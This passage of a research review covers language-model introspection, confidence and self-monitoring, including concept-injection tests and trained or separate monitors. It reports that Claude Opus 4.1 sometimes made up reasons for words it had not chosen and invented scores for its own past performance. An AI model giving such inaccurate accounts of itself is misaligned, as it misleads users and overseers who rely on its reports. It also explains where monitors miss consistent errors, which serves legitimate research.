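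The model could have worked this out by rereading the conversation and judging that "bread" was an odd response. To test this, Lindsey added the bread vector to the hidden states for the original sentence, before the planted reply. Opus 4.1 then accepted the word as its own more often, and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of it. Adding the vector for a different word, or adding the bread vector after the planted reply, did not have this effect.

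The text was the same in each case, so the model's answer must have depended partly on its earlier hidden states. Lindsey suggests that the model compares the word in its turn with what it had been about to say. This modest ability is useful in a long conversation, where a model needs to distinguish its own guesses from what the user has told it. But the comparison can easily go wrong. In the same experiment, the model claimed to have chosen a word that it hadn't.

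The effect was strongest when Lindsey changed a layer just over halfway through the model. Changing the layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts, about two thirds of the way through, had no effect here. He concludes that the two abilities rely on different mechanisms, so a model that does well on one test of self-knowledge may not do well on another.

### A prompt with the same effect as an injection

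An injection makes the model's hidden states unusual, so a model that could detect only that something was unusual would pass Lindsey's main test. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which a prompt, rather than an injection, made the model's state unusual. The prompt told the model, among other things, that it was obsessed with a concept and had to relate everything to it.

At first, the models could choose only between "injection" and "no injection". Gemma 3 27B detected 10.9% of real injections and never reported one when nothing had happened. But it reported an injection in 48.5% of the trials with the obsessive prompt. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B made the same kind of mistake.

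The researchers then added a third option, so that the models could attribute the effect to the prompt. They tried two wordings. With a conversational one, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Used the obsessive prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

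When there was an injection, the model named the prompt as the cause almost as often as the injection. Singh and colleagues conclude that models may be sensitive to irregularity in general, and that the models' reports do not show awareness of their hidden states in particular.

The last row complicates this, because the model could have identified the obsessive prompt just by reading it, yet it answered "nothing" more than half the time. Its problem with the task therefore goes beyond introspection. The model also answered "injection" more than twice as often after a real injection as after the obsessive prompt, so it was not treating the two alike.

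The choice of layer may also have made the task harder. Singh and colleagues searched for the setting at which each model detected injections best, and for Llama 3.1 70B this was layer 2 in their main results. The model has about 80 layers, so changing the hidden states at layer 2 is not very different from changing the words. Lindsey's injections worked best at much later layers, where they might be easier to tell apart from text.

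Even so, the objection to the original design holds. A test with only normal and injected trials can't distinguish a model that monitors its hidden states from one that reacts to anything strange.

### Detecting an injection without identifying it

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3 235B detected up to 53.9% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B up to 31.7%. They named the right concept far less often, in at most 13.9% of trials for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama. Neither model gave a false alarm, but only 30 Qwen trials and 50 Llama trials had no injection. The detection rates exclude incoherent replies, which were common at some settings.

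When Qwen named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models had partial knowledge of the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "toast" for "bread".

Other results also separate detecting an injection from identifying it. When the researchers stopped adding the vector once the prompt ended, Qwen detected injections about as often as before but mentioned the right concept much less often. It also gave correct names later in its replies than wrong ones. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something has happened and then guess what it was, and that the continuing injection sometimes pushes them towards the right word.

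They also found that injections make a model more likely to agree with strange claims. At one setting, Qwen agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it agreed with either claim at that setting, so a general tendency to agree can't account for all of its detections. But it accounts for some of them, and Lindsey's simpler yes-or-no questions would not have revealed this tendency.

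At many layers, an injected model was as likely to report that another model had been injected as to report that it had been injected itself. An earlier version of the paper treated the layers where this did not happen as evidence of direct access to internal states. Lederman and Mahowald have since lost confidence in that argument because the prompt about another model was much longer, and detection also fell when they wrote a similarly long prompt about the model itself.

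They still call the remaining ability introspection, whereas Singh and colleagues do not. The disagreement is partly about the word, since both groups say that the models respond to something unusual. Lindsey also suggested that an anomaly-detection mechanism might explain his results.

### How the detection works

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), including Lindsey, traced how Gemma 3 27B detects injected thoughts. They found features in the later layers, which they call gates, that push the model towards answering "No" to the question about injected thoughts. Other features, in layers soon after the injection, respond to many different injected vectors and suppress the gates. When the suppression is strong enough, the model answers "Yes". Naming the concept depends mostly on other parts of the model, in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's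 conclusion.

The researchers took pairs of concepts that the model detected well and injected the difference between their vectors and, separately, its opposite. The model detected both injections in 23.3% of pairs. This could not happen if a single direction in the hidden states controlled the answer, so detection must depend on more than one.

Among other things, Singh and colleagues would expect a representation of abnormal processing to respond to many kinds of disturbance. But a good anomaly detector would do so too. To tell the two apart, it would help to know whether the features that suppress the gates also respond to an obsessive prompt, and whether the model uses those features for anything other than answering this question.

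Training can also hide a signal. Chat models learn to deny having thoughts, and Macar and colleagues suspected that this made them deny injections too. When they removed the direction in the hidden states that leads the model to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Lederman and Mahowald found something similar without changing the models. When Qwen and Llama denied an injection, the odds of "yes" over "no" in their middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without an injection, but the later layers suppressed this signal.

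But training also creates the ability. Before post-training, Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there had been one. OLMo 3.1 32B has published versions from each stage of training, and the ability appeared only after training on pairs of replies, which makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse one. Training on the better replies alone did not produce it. Nobody designed this training to teach models about their hidden states, so the ability is an example of a learned signal without a dedicated component.

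### Claude and the open models

Singh and colleagues could not run their three-way test on Claude, because outsiders can't change its hidden states. Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the Claude models Lindsey tested, might do better than Llama or Qwen at telling an injection from a prompt, and another of his experiments gives some reason to think so. He injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence. The models could often both name the concept when asked what they were thinking about and repeat the sentence word for word, so the injection and the text remained distinct inside the model. But each question specified which of the two to retrieve, whereas in the three-way test the model has to work out where an effect came from.

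On the other hand, Llama 3.1 70B reproduced Claude's pattern of results in the two-way test, with a higher detection rate, but failed the three-way test. Success in Lindsey's main experiment therefore doesn't guarantee success in the harder version. Anthropic could settle the question for Claude by running the three-way test on it. Lindsey's results predate Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they may underestimate what newer models can do.

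### Reporting the influence of a document

Suppose a model answers "New York" and the user asks whether the sentence about the Britannica influenced it. To report accurately from its hidden states, the model would have to detect the influence, identify the claim responsible and recognise that the claim came from the text. There is only weak evidence that models can do each of these. In the experiments on false claims, the models' reports were no better than a classifier's guesses from two names. In the injection experiments, open models could often detect that something was wrong but usually couldn't identify it, and they confused injections with prompts.

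Ordinary context may also give a model less to detect. An injected vector disturbs the hidden states in a way that reading would not, while a false sentence in a document affects them as any other text does. Users rarely warn a model that something may be interfering with it, and without a warning, the models Macar and colleagues tested detected fewer injections and gave more false alarms.

A model's statement about whether a document affected its answer is therefore poor evidence, even if nothing in its training taught it to mislead. The statement may still be right, because the model can reread the conversation and infer that "New York" must have come from the sentence about the Britannica.

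Users can test the document's influence more directly by asking the question again in a new conversation without it, which requires no introspection from the model. If the answer consistently changes from New York to Paris over several attempts, the document made the difference. This test would miss cases where a false claim was strongly present during the reasoning but didn't change the answer. Researchers still need to examine the hidden states to find those.

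## Confidence that models act on

A model may be able to use a signal it can't describe. Animals can't report how sure they are, so psychologists let them decline difficult trials and check whether they decline the ones they would have failed. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts this approach for chat models in two games.

Ackerman avoided asking models about themselves because they have learned from human writing about inner experience and can imitate it convincingly. Ackerman instead used games in which expressing doubt doesn't help, and a model does well only if its choices fit its own chances of being right.

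### The Delegate Game

Each model first took a baseline test of difficult questions, 447 on science from GPQA and 500 on facts from SimpleQA, both in multiple-choice and short-answer form. It then played a game in which it saw questions from the test again in a new conversation and could either answer each one or delegate it to a teammate. The goal was to get as many right answers as possible for the team. The prompt included a record of 50 earlier questions so the model could estimate how good the teammate was.

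A model might delegate hard questions just because they would look hard to anyone. Ackerman therefore controlled for topic, type of answer, length, the share of characters that weren't letters and, for the science questions, human ratings of difficulty. Where token probabilities were available, he also used the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. The main measure was a partial correlation, which for a single control is

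r = (r_ca − r_cd × r_ad) / √((1 − r_cd²)(1 − r_ad²))

Here c is whether the model was right at baseline, a is whether it chose to answer in the game, and d is how easy the question looks. Suppose c and a correlate at 0.30, and each correlates with d at 0.40. The partial correlation between c and a, controlling for d, is then (0.30 − 0.16) / 0.84 = 0.17, so apparent difficulty accounts for almost half of the original relationship.

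Many of the models, which dated from early 2024 to August 2025, still had a significant partial correlation. But the highest was only 0.3, and few models had a significant one on all four sets of questions. Newer models generally did better, although GPT-5 did poorly, perhaps because it was so reluctant to delegate. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better of the two players would have achieved alone, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA.

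Claude Opus 4.1 also did worse than its general ability would suggest. When the prompt left room for explanations, it sometimes made up a score for how well it had done on the earlier questions. In one reply it claimed 22% and delegated, and in another it claimed 64% and answered. These explanations would have been a poor guide to the model's confidence.

Models also used surface features of questions poorly when deciding what to delegate. Several were more likely to delegate factual questions that asked for a number, although they had answered those more accurately than average. Nearly 30% of the features that significantly predicted delegation predicted it in the wrong direction, as this one did.

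### What the token probabilities suggest

Being right at baseline is a crude measure of confidence, because a model can be sure and wrong. For multiple-choice questions, Ackerman also used the entropy of the model's baseline probabilities,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of option i. With four options, H is 0 if one option has all the probability and 2 if they share it equally. Lower entropy at baseline predicted answering instead of delegating in most models, with a partial correlation of nearly 0.5 in the best one.

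The model could not see its baseline probabilities during the game. Ackerman suggests that an internal signal influences both the probabilities and the decision to delegate, though some feature of the questions that he didn't control for could also contribute.

Confidence could also affect delegation in a simpler way. In the main game, the model replies with either an answer or the letter T for "teammate", so T competes with the answers for probability. Suppose T always gets 0.30. If the model gives option A 0.60, it answers A. If it spreads the remaining 0.70 over four options, none above 0.20, T is the most likely reply and the model delegates. The model would then delegate when unsure without any separate process to assess its confidence.

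Ackerman checked this with a version in which the model first chose only whether to answer or delegate, then saw the question again if it had chosen to answer. The correlations were smaller but remained in most of the models he selected for this test, so competition between letters can't explain the whole effect.

When Ackerman asked models how confident they were, their ratings depended more on how difficult the questions looked than their decisions in the game did. In most cases, the ratings also depended less on baseline entropy than the decisions did.

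### The Second Chance Game

The other game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question from the baseline test, is told that its earlier answer was wrong, and has to give a different one. The prompt doesn't include the earlier answer, and the claim that it was wrong may be false. A model that can work out what it would have said should avoid repeating it.

Answers can change for no good reason, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version that described the earlier response as "lost in transmission" and asked the model to choose again. If g is the share of answers that change in the game and n is the share in the neutral version, the score is

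(g − n) / (1 − n)

With g = 0.5 and n = 0.2, the score is 0.375. A model that always changed its answer in the game would score 1. The best models changed their answers about half as often as they should have.

A model could also score above zero by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or adding noise to its choice. Ackerman tested for these strategies in models whose probabilities were available. A model that anticipates its answer should tend to switch to the option that was its second choice in the baseline test. It should also do better than chance on questions it first got wrong, and its probabilities should not become more spread out.

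| Model | Science questions | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | Passed every check | Passed every check |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, no reasoning | Passed every check | No extra changes |
| Grok 3, Qwen 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning | Probabilities more spread out | Probabilities more spread out |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash Lite, with reasoning | Second choice not favoured | Second choice not favoured |
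| Gemini 2 Flash | No extra changes | Probabilities more spread out |
| DeepSeek Chat | No extra changes | Second choice not favoured |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No extra changes | No extra changes |

The three OpenAI models therefore provide the best evidence, even though OpenAI's models generally delegated too rarely in the other game. Ackerman concludes that anticipating an answer and judging confidence in it are separate abilities, and that post-training may affect both.

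However, models changed their answers more often when they had been uncertain at baseline. If a model can foresee its answer, it should be best at avoiding that answer when it is most certain what the answer would be. The results look more like a weak push away from the most likely option, which changes the answer only when another option is nearly as likely.

### Changing confidence inside the model

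In Ackerman's games, models' confidence correlates with their decisions, but that doesn't establish that one causes the other. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested for causation by changing models' hidden states. They first measured the models' confidence on 1,000 four-option questions, adapted from SimpleQA, that the models had to answer. They then asked the same questions with abstention as a fifth option.

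GPT-4o's abstentions roughly followed the rule

P(abstain) = σ((0.77 − c) / 0.20)

where c is its confidence from token probabilities, adjusted to match its accuracy on other questions, and σ is the same function as in a probe. At 77% confidence, the model was equally likely to answer or abstain. At 57%, the rule gives a 73% chance of abstaining, and at 97% a 27% chance. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as the difficulty of the question, its wording or how easily a search could find relevant sources.

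Following this rule did not help GPT-4o much. It abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer all of them. Abstaining at random would have left accuracy at about 63.7%.

Kumaran and colleagues ran the causal test on Gemma 3 27B. They took the model's average hidden state over 25 high-confidence questions and subtracted its average over 25 low-confidence ones. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the difference would not just reflect accuracy. They then added or subtracted a small multiple of this vector while the model handled 500 other questions. The model abstained on 28.2% of them without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

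This is a large effect, but the vector may represent something other than confidence. The researchers chose the two groups of questions by subtracting the probability of abstaining from the probability of the best answer, in prompts that already offered abstention. The model was therefore also closest to abstaining on the low-confidence questions, so the vector may partly represent "choose option 5". Lavi and colleagues' direction for unanswerable questions has the same ambiguity. A further analysis attributed 67% of the effect to probability moving from abstention to the answers, but this shift is hard to separate from the change in abstention it is supposed to explain.

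In another experiment, the researchers told models to abstain if their confidence was below a given threshold, and varied the threshold from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as it rose, but was too cautious. With confidence c in percent, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was about

T = 1.80c − 97.6

GPT-4o abstained 46% of the time at 80% confidence, even though that was far above the threshold. Gemma mostly ignored the original instruction and followed it only after the researchers tried 20 rewordings and picked the most effective. A model can evidently use its confidence to follow a rule, but how well depends on the model and the wording.

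### Confidence that forms before anyone asks for it

When a user asks how sure a model is, the model might work out a rating then or report one it formed earlier. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence for the second, again mainly in Gemma 3 27B. The prompt contained a trivia question, the model's answer, a line break and then the request for a rating. A token can draw information only from earlier tokens, so the hidden state at the line break can't reflect the request.

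The researchers changed this hidden state in several ways:

- Adding a high-confidence or low-confidence vector at the line break raised or lowered the rating. The same change at the next token did nothing.
- Replacing the answer's tokens with average values pushed the rating to the lowest level. Restoring only the original hidden state at the line break brought back part of the lost confidence.
- Copying in the hidden state from a question with a low rating lowered the rating of a confident answer, even though the text stayed the same. Copying from another confident answer caused only general disruption.

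They also blocked attention between selected tokens. When the token that produces the rating could not attend to the question or answer, the rating changed about 10% of the time, no more than in a control test. When it could not attend to the line break, the rating changed about 21% of the time, but only with a short prompt. With a longer one, blocking the line break had no effect, possibly because the information had also reached some of the hundred or more tokens in between.

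The rating therefore depends on internal states that existed before the request. Those states contain information beyond the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Hidden states at the line break accounted for 38% of the variation in ratings, while six measures based on token probabilities together accounted for 10%. Despite this extra information, the ratings were worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75).

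Kumaran and colleagues describe this as second-order confidence, meaning that the model evaluates its answer separately from producing it. Singh and colleagues use "second-order" more strictly, for a state that represents another internal state. The evaluation at the line break might only judge how well the answer fits the question, which would be useful to the model but would not meet the stricter definition.

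### Recognising a wrong answer

A model that always picks its most probable answer can't discover a mistake by checking which answer was most probable, so it needs another assessment that can disagree with its choice. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the signal at the line break provides that assessment. Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions and rated its confidence. It then saw each answer again, judged whether the answer was correct, and gave a second answer.

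Gemma approved 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so it caught about a third of its mistakes. Its overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Among the wrong answers, token probabilities predicted which ones the model would reject no better than chance (AUROC 0.481), while its earlier confidence ratings did better (0.737). A probe on the line break's hidden state predicted the rejections best, with an AUROC of 0.89 or 0.96 depending on the analysis, even though the model had not yet been asked for a verdict at that point.

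To test the signal's effect, the researchers again replaced the answer's tokens with average values. They measured how well Gemma distinguished right answers from wrong ones using

d′ = z(share of right answers approved) − z(share of wrong answers approved)

where z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A model that can't tell the two apart has a d′ of 0. Replacing the tokens cut d′ from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the line break's original hidden state at one layer brought it back to 0.89.

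Erasing the line break's hidden state in otherwise normal text had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same information. Erasing both did more damage at some layers than erasing the last token alone, so the model can retrieve its assessment from at least two places, including the line break.

When Gemma replaced a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time, and its stated confidence did not predict which replacements would succeed (AUROC 0.524). The probe did only slightly better at 0.614, though it reached between 0.81 and 0.86 when the model was checking wrong answers that the researchers had supplied. A model's rejection of its own answer is therefore weak evidence that it knows the right one.

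### Confidence in being right and readiness to commit

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) found that models' stated confidence is a better predictor of whether they will commit to an answer than of whether the answer is right. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to an imaginary user or reply "I don't know". Across the experiments, the ratings' AUROC was 0.16 higher on average for predicting this decision than for predicting whether the answer was right.

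That gap could arise even if the ratings were genuine estimates of accuracy. If a model withheld every answer it rated below 70, its ratings would perfectly predict its decisions, even if they were often wrong about the answers. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that token probabilities could predict. In the four models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not whether the answer was right (0.49). A rating of 90 may thus partly reflect the model's willingness to stand by an answer rather than a 90% chance that the answer is right.

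The hidden states followed the same pattern. In Gemma 4 31B, one probe at the token just after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular.

Kumaran also steered Gemma 4 with a vector that avoids the main ambiguity in the earlier experiment. The vector came from the difference between answers with high and low confidence ratings, before any prompt had mentioned abstention, and excluded the part shared with token probabilities. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, possibly because Gemma 4 abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering. This is better evidence that a state related to stated confidence can affect behaviour, though that state is only weakly related to whether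 the answers are correct.

Kumaran suggests that training may reward models for sounding suitably confident or cautious, whether or not their stated confidence matches their accuracy. Confidence ratings are even less informative if irrelevant text in the context can raise them.

### Useful judgements, poor self-knowledge

In Cacioli's test battery, where models could withdraw an answer after giving it, accuracy was almost unrelated to the ability to pick out and withdraw wrong answers, with a correlation of 0.16 across the models. GLM-5 was the most accurate of the 19 ranked models but came ninth at selective withdrawal, while Claude Haiku 4.5 came 13th for accuracy and second for selective withdrawal. Cacioli overstates this mismatch by describing the two rankings as largely inverted.

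A model can also rank its answers well and still misjudge its overall accuracy. Suppose it gets 80 out of 100 questions right, with a confidence of 0.5 in each right answer and 0.2 in each wrong one. Its ranking is perfect. But if it delegates whenever its confidence is below 0.6, to a teammate who is right 60% of the time on any question, it will delegate everything and the team will get about 60 right. It could have got 80 by answering every question itself, or about 92 by delegating only the 20 it would get wrong.

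GPT-5 shows a similar pattern in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), which tested models on dated facts such as stock prices and interest-rate decisions. It answered 76% of the facts correctly but claimed to know only 38%. Of the facts it said it didn't know, it got 61% right. If all three figures cover the same facts, GPT-5 must have been right about nearly every fact it claimed to know. Its claims to know a fact would then be reliable, but they would leave out about half the facts it answered correctly.

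Models can also be overconfident. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* reports that several leading models grew more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps. Their decisions about which tasks to attempt were roughly rational given how often they expected to succeed, but they expected to succeed too often. Earlier failures in the same context made some of the models less overconfident, but not others.

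The newest models still seem to have this problem. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don’t know who they are*, asked recent Claude and OpenAI models about themselves without the system prompt that would normally identify them. They recognised their family, such as Claude, but not their size or version. They also misjudged their abilities, and the more recent ones tended to underestimate them. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's flagship, and Haiku 5.5, one of its small models, gave themselves similar scores on an index that combines many benchmarks.

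Variengien then gave models web access and coding tools to test themselves, but the models barely changed their estimates. Most of the changes came from models working out when their training data ended and assuming they must be a model released after that date, rather than from their test results. Variengien describes these as quick experimental results, so the details may not hold up, but the findings are hard to reconcile with models having an accurate view of their own abilities.

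A model can judge its confidence in a single answer from the question and the answer, which are both in its context, but to know its overall ability it needs something like a record of past results. Training on millions of tasks changes a model's parameters but doesn't necessarily leave it such a record. Variengien suggests that models instead judge their ability from training data about older, weaker models. That would explain why some models underestimate themselves, but not why others are overconfident on long tasks.

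### What extends to understanding a document

Nearly all these experiments use questions about facts, science or maths that the model has to answer from memory or by reasoning. A model may have low confidence when asked who won an award in 2010, but not when it misreads a notice it was given.

The closest test of reading in the four studies led by Kumaran repeats the error-detection experiment with MNLI. In this dataset, the model gets a short text and a statement, and decides whether the text supports the statement, contradicts it or does neither. The main findings from hidden states held up on the subset of items that Kumaran and colleagues analysed. A probe at the line break could predict which corrections would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.862. Predicting this was easier than with trivia, because a model that rejects one of three labels has only two left. The signal for detecting errors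 also transferred to some extent between trivia and MNLI, which suggests it is not limited to remembered facts. But the texts are very short, so the model doesn't have to find anything in a long document.

Cacioli's learning tasks also depend on the prompt, which defines invented words such as "blicket". Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model overall at withdrawing wrong answers, was weakest on these tasks. It withdrew wrong answers only 8 percentage points more often than right ones, compared with 93 points on tasks comparing the sizes of numbers. On six deliberately misleading items, 17 of the 20 models got every answer wrong, and kept and bet on every one. Six items are too few to establish much, and the models may have understood the definitions but failed to generalise from them.

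A check on whether an answer fits its question could also miss the most important reading errors. "At nine" is a suitable answer to "When does it open on Saturday?", even if the notice gives only weekday hours. To catch that mistake, the model must also check the answer against the notice. Researchers could test whether it does by adding or removing the Saturday hours while keeping the question and answer fixed. They would then measure whether the hidden state after the answer changes and whether the model withdraws the answer.

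## Attempts to add self-monitoring by training or with a separate monitor

Developers can train a model to judge its own answers or use a second model to judge them. Either way, the monitor needs a signal that separates good answers from bad ones. Training can produce a signal that works well on most questions but misses mistakes the model makes consistently.

### Training models to predict their accuracy

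Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and the models had to answer without written reasoning. The test questions came from categories missing from the training data. For example, models trained on anatomy and surgery were tested on subjects including ophthalmology.

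For each training question, the researchers recorded the probability p that the original model gave to the right option. They then took a copy of the model, added a small set of trainable parameters and put a probe on its last layer. Training adjusted both to bring the probe's output m closer to p, by reducing

loss = √(average of (m − p)²)

This left the copy unable to answer questions, so in practice it would serve as a separate monitor. It receives the question and the options but not the answer, and using it means processing every question twice.

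Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy on the test questions (0.04). The trained probes reached a correlation of 0.73. The comparison changed both the training and the method of measuring confidence, so some of the gain may come from reading a probe instead of asking for a number.

### Accuracy and consistency

The probes had learned to track two different things. In arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, their predictions followed accuracy. In the other subjects they followed what Yax and colleagues call output consistency,

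consistency = 1 − H / log₂ M

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. Consistency is 1 if one option has all the probability and 0 if the options share it equally. It doesn't depend on which option is right.

Suppose a model has to pick the capital of Australia from four cities. It gives Sydney a probability of 0.97 and each of the other three, including Canberra, 0.01. The entropy is about 0.24, so consistency is 1 − 0.24 / 2 = 0.88. The table compares this with two other invented questions.

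| Question | Probabilities, right option first | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the model knows | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| One it has to guess | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Capital of Australia | 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

A monitor that tracks consistency gives the first and last questions the same score. Software that rechecks every answer scoring below 0.5 will recheck the guess but not the answer "Sydney."

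Qwen3.5 9B showed this pattern on the medical test. The probe's predictions correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. They were far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option, and they never fell below 25%, the score for random guessing, although the model's accuracy often did. On arithmetic, the predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

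Similarity to the training data seems to explain the difference. When probes were trained on arithmetic, their predictions matched accuracy on arithmetic questions but consistency on questions about medicine and academic subjects. Yax and colleagues also measured the distance from each of 38,581 test questions to its 100 nearest training questions. The greater the distance, the more closely the predictions matched consistency rather than accuracy.

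The probes learned to follow consistency early in training. With more training on medicine and academic subjects, they came to match accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but still followed consistency on the test questions. Yax and colleagues compare the accuracy signal to what an outside observer could learn by watching the model answer similar questions. Another possibility in arithmetic is that the copy, trained on 108,000 questions, may have improved at arithmetic itself, and so at recognising sums that the original model would get wrong.

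A probe on a model's final layer might simply pick up the probabilities that define consistency, since that layer is about to produce them. To check, the researchers retrained everything with the probe halfway through the layers. The correlation with accuracy on the test questions fell to 0.55, but the probes still followed consistency. In arithmetic, they no longer followed accuracy much more closely than consistency.

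Consistency is still a sensible signal, because when a competent model puts nearly all its probability on one option, that option is usually right. Yax and colleagues also cite research in which people's confidence in what they saw followed their consistency more closely than their accuracy.

### A document misread the same way every time

These experiments included no documents, so applying their results to context requires some inference. Suppose the library notice does give Saturday hours in a footnote, and the model overlooks them. If the model gives "At nine" a probability of 0.97, a monitor that tracks consistency will report high confidence and miss the mistake, just as repeated sampling would.

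The accuracy signal might catch the mistake if the training data included similar ones. A monitor trained on hundreds of notices in which the model missed a footnote could learn to rate the model as unreliable on notices with footnotes. But the developer would first have to collect examples of that mistake, and the signal might not catch a different one.

Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect its consistent errors from its internal signals, since a firmly held false belief can produce the same signal as a true one. Their probes made predictions before the model answered, so their results don't establish that this holds afterwards. When Gemma rechecked its trivia answers, it identified some of the wrong ones, including some whose token probabilities were not low, so some firmly held errors may be detectable after the model answers.

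When a model misreads a document, the correct information is still in the context, unlike when it has a false belief about Australia. Asking the model to quote the line that gives the Saturday hours might work better than repeating the original question, because it makes the model search the same text in a different way.

### How far trained confidence carries over

In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to give an answer and a confidence estimate in the same reply. This takes less computation than using a second model or repeated sampling.

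The expensive part comes during training. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question and calculated s, the share that matched the most common answer. They then looked up a(s), the accuracy on all questions in the dataset with the same level of agreement. The confidence that the model learned to state was

target = a(s) + ε

where ε is a random number between −0.05 and 0.05, which encourages the model to use a wider range of values. If eight of the ten answers agree, and answers with that much agreement are right 35% of the time, the target is about 0.35.

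The table gives the results for GPT-4.1-mini after training on academic questions, school maths and trivia together.

| Test questions | AUROC before | AUROC after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| School maths | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Trivia | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Common misconceptions (new) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
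| Medicine (new) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Law (new) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

AUROC rose by an average of 0.17 on the kinds of questions used in training and 0.05 on new kinds. Calibration improved greatly on the kinds used in training and modestly on questions about medicine and law, but it got worse on questions about common misconceptions.

The researchers' choice of questions may exaggerate this contrast. They filtered both the training and test questions from the three training datasets, removing many on which all ten answers agreed. This lowered the model's accuracy and probably made its original overconfidence look worse than it would on ordinary questions. The filtering may also have taught the model to expect a low success rate, which would help on tests from those datasets but make it too cautious elsewhere.

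The medical questions come from MetaMedQA, the benchmark that Griot and colleagues used. Training improved the model's confidence on this benchmark without using any of its questions, so at least part of the weakness they reported can be corrected.

Steyvers and colleagues also tested whether the skill carries over to choosing which of two questions the model is more likely to answer correctly. Training on single ratings didn't improve these choices, and training on the choices didn't improve the ratings. The researchers conclude that the models learned two separate routines. Training GPT-4.1-mini on both tasks together gave better results on new subjects, with an AUROC of 0.79 on the medical questions. Llama's ratings also improved, but its choices were worse than after training on choices alone.

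This training cannot teach a model to recognise consistent mistakes, because the target depends only on how well the sampled answers agree. If the model is right on 70% of the questions where all ten answers match, every one of those questions gets a target near 0.70, including those it got wrong all ten times. The correct answers are used only to convert agreement into a probability. When Steyvers and colleagues trained the model on raw agreement instead, it ranked its answers about as well, but its calibration error on academic questions was 0.31 rather than 0.05.

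A better target alone may not solve the problem. Yax and colleagues trained their probes to predict the probability of the right answer, but the probes still tracked consistency on unfamiliar questions.

### A second model that reads the conversation

A separate model may make different mistakes from the one it monitors, so it might catch errors that the first would repeat. Joren and colleagues used a second model to produce sufficiency labels from the text, and combined those labels with confidence.

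In *Detect, Explain, Escalate*, Ghassel, Li and Zhu (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to detect dialogue breakdowns, which are replies so incoherent, irrelevant or contradictory that they disrupt the conversation. In one example, an assistant says it's nice to go shopping alone, then a few turns later says it's fun to go with somebody. Groups of 15 to 30 people judged each reply to provide the training labels, and Llama was also trained on explanations written by a larger model.

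The monitor reads the conversation and the assistant's draft reply, but has no access to the assistant's hidden states or probabilities. It labels the draft, states its confidence and writes a short explanation. If it finds no breakdown and is confident enough, the user receives the draft. Otherwise, a larger model uses the explanation to rewrite the reply.

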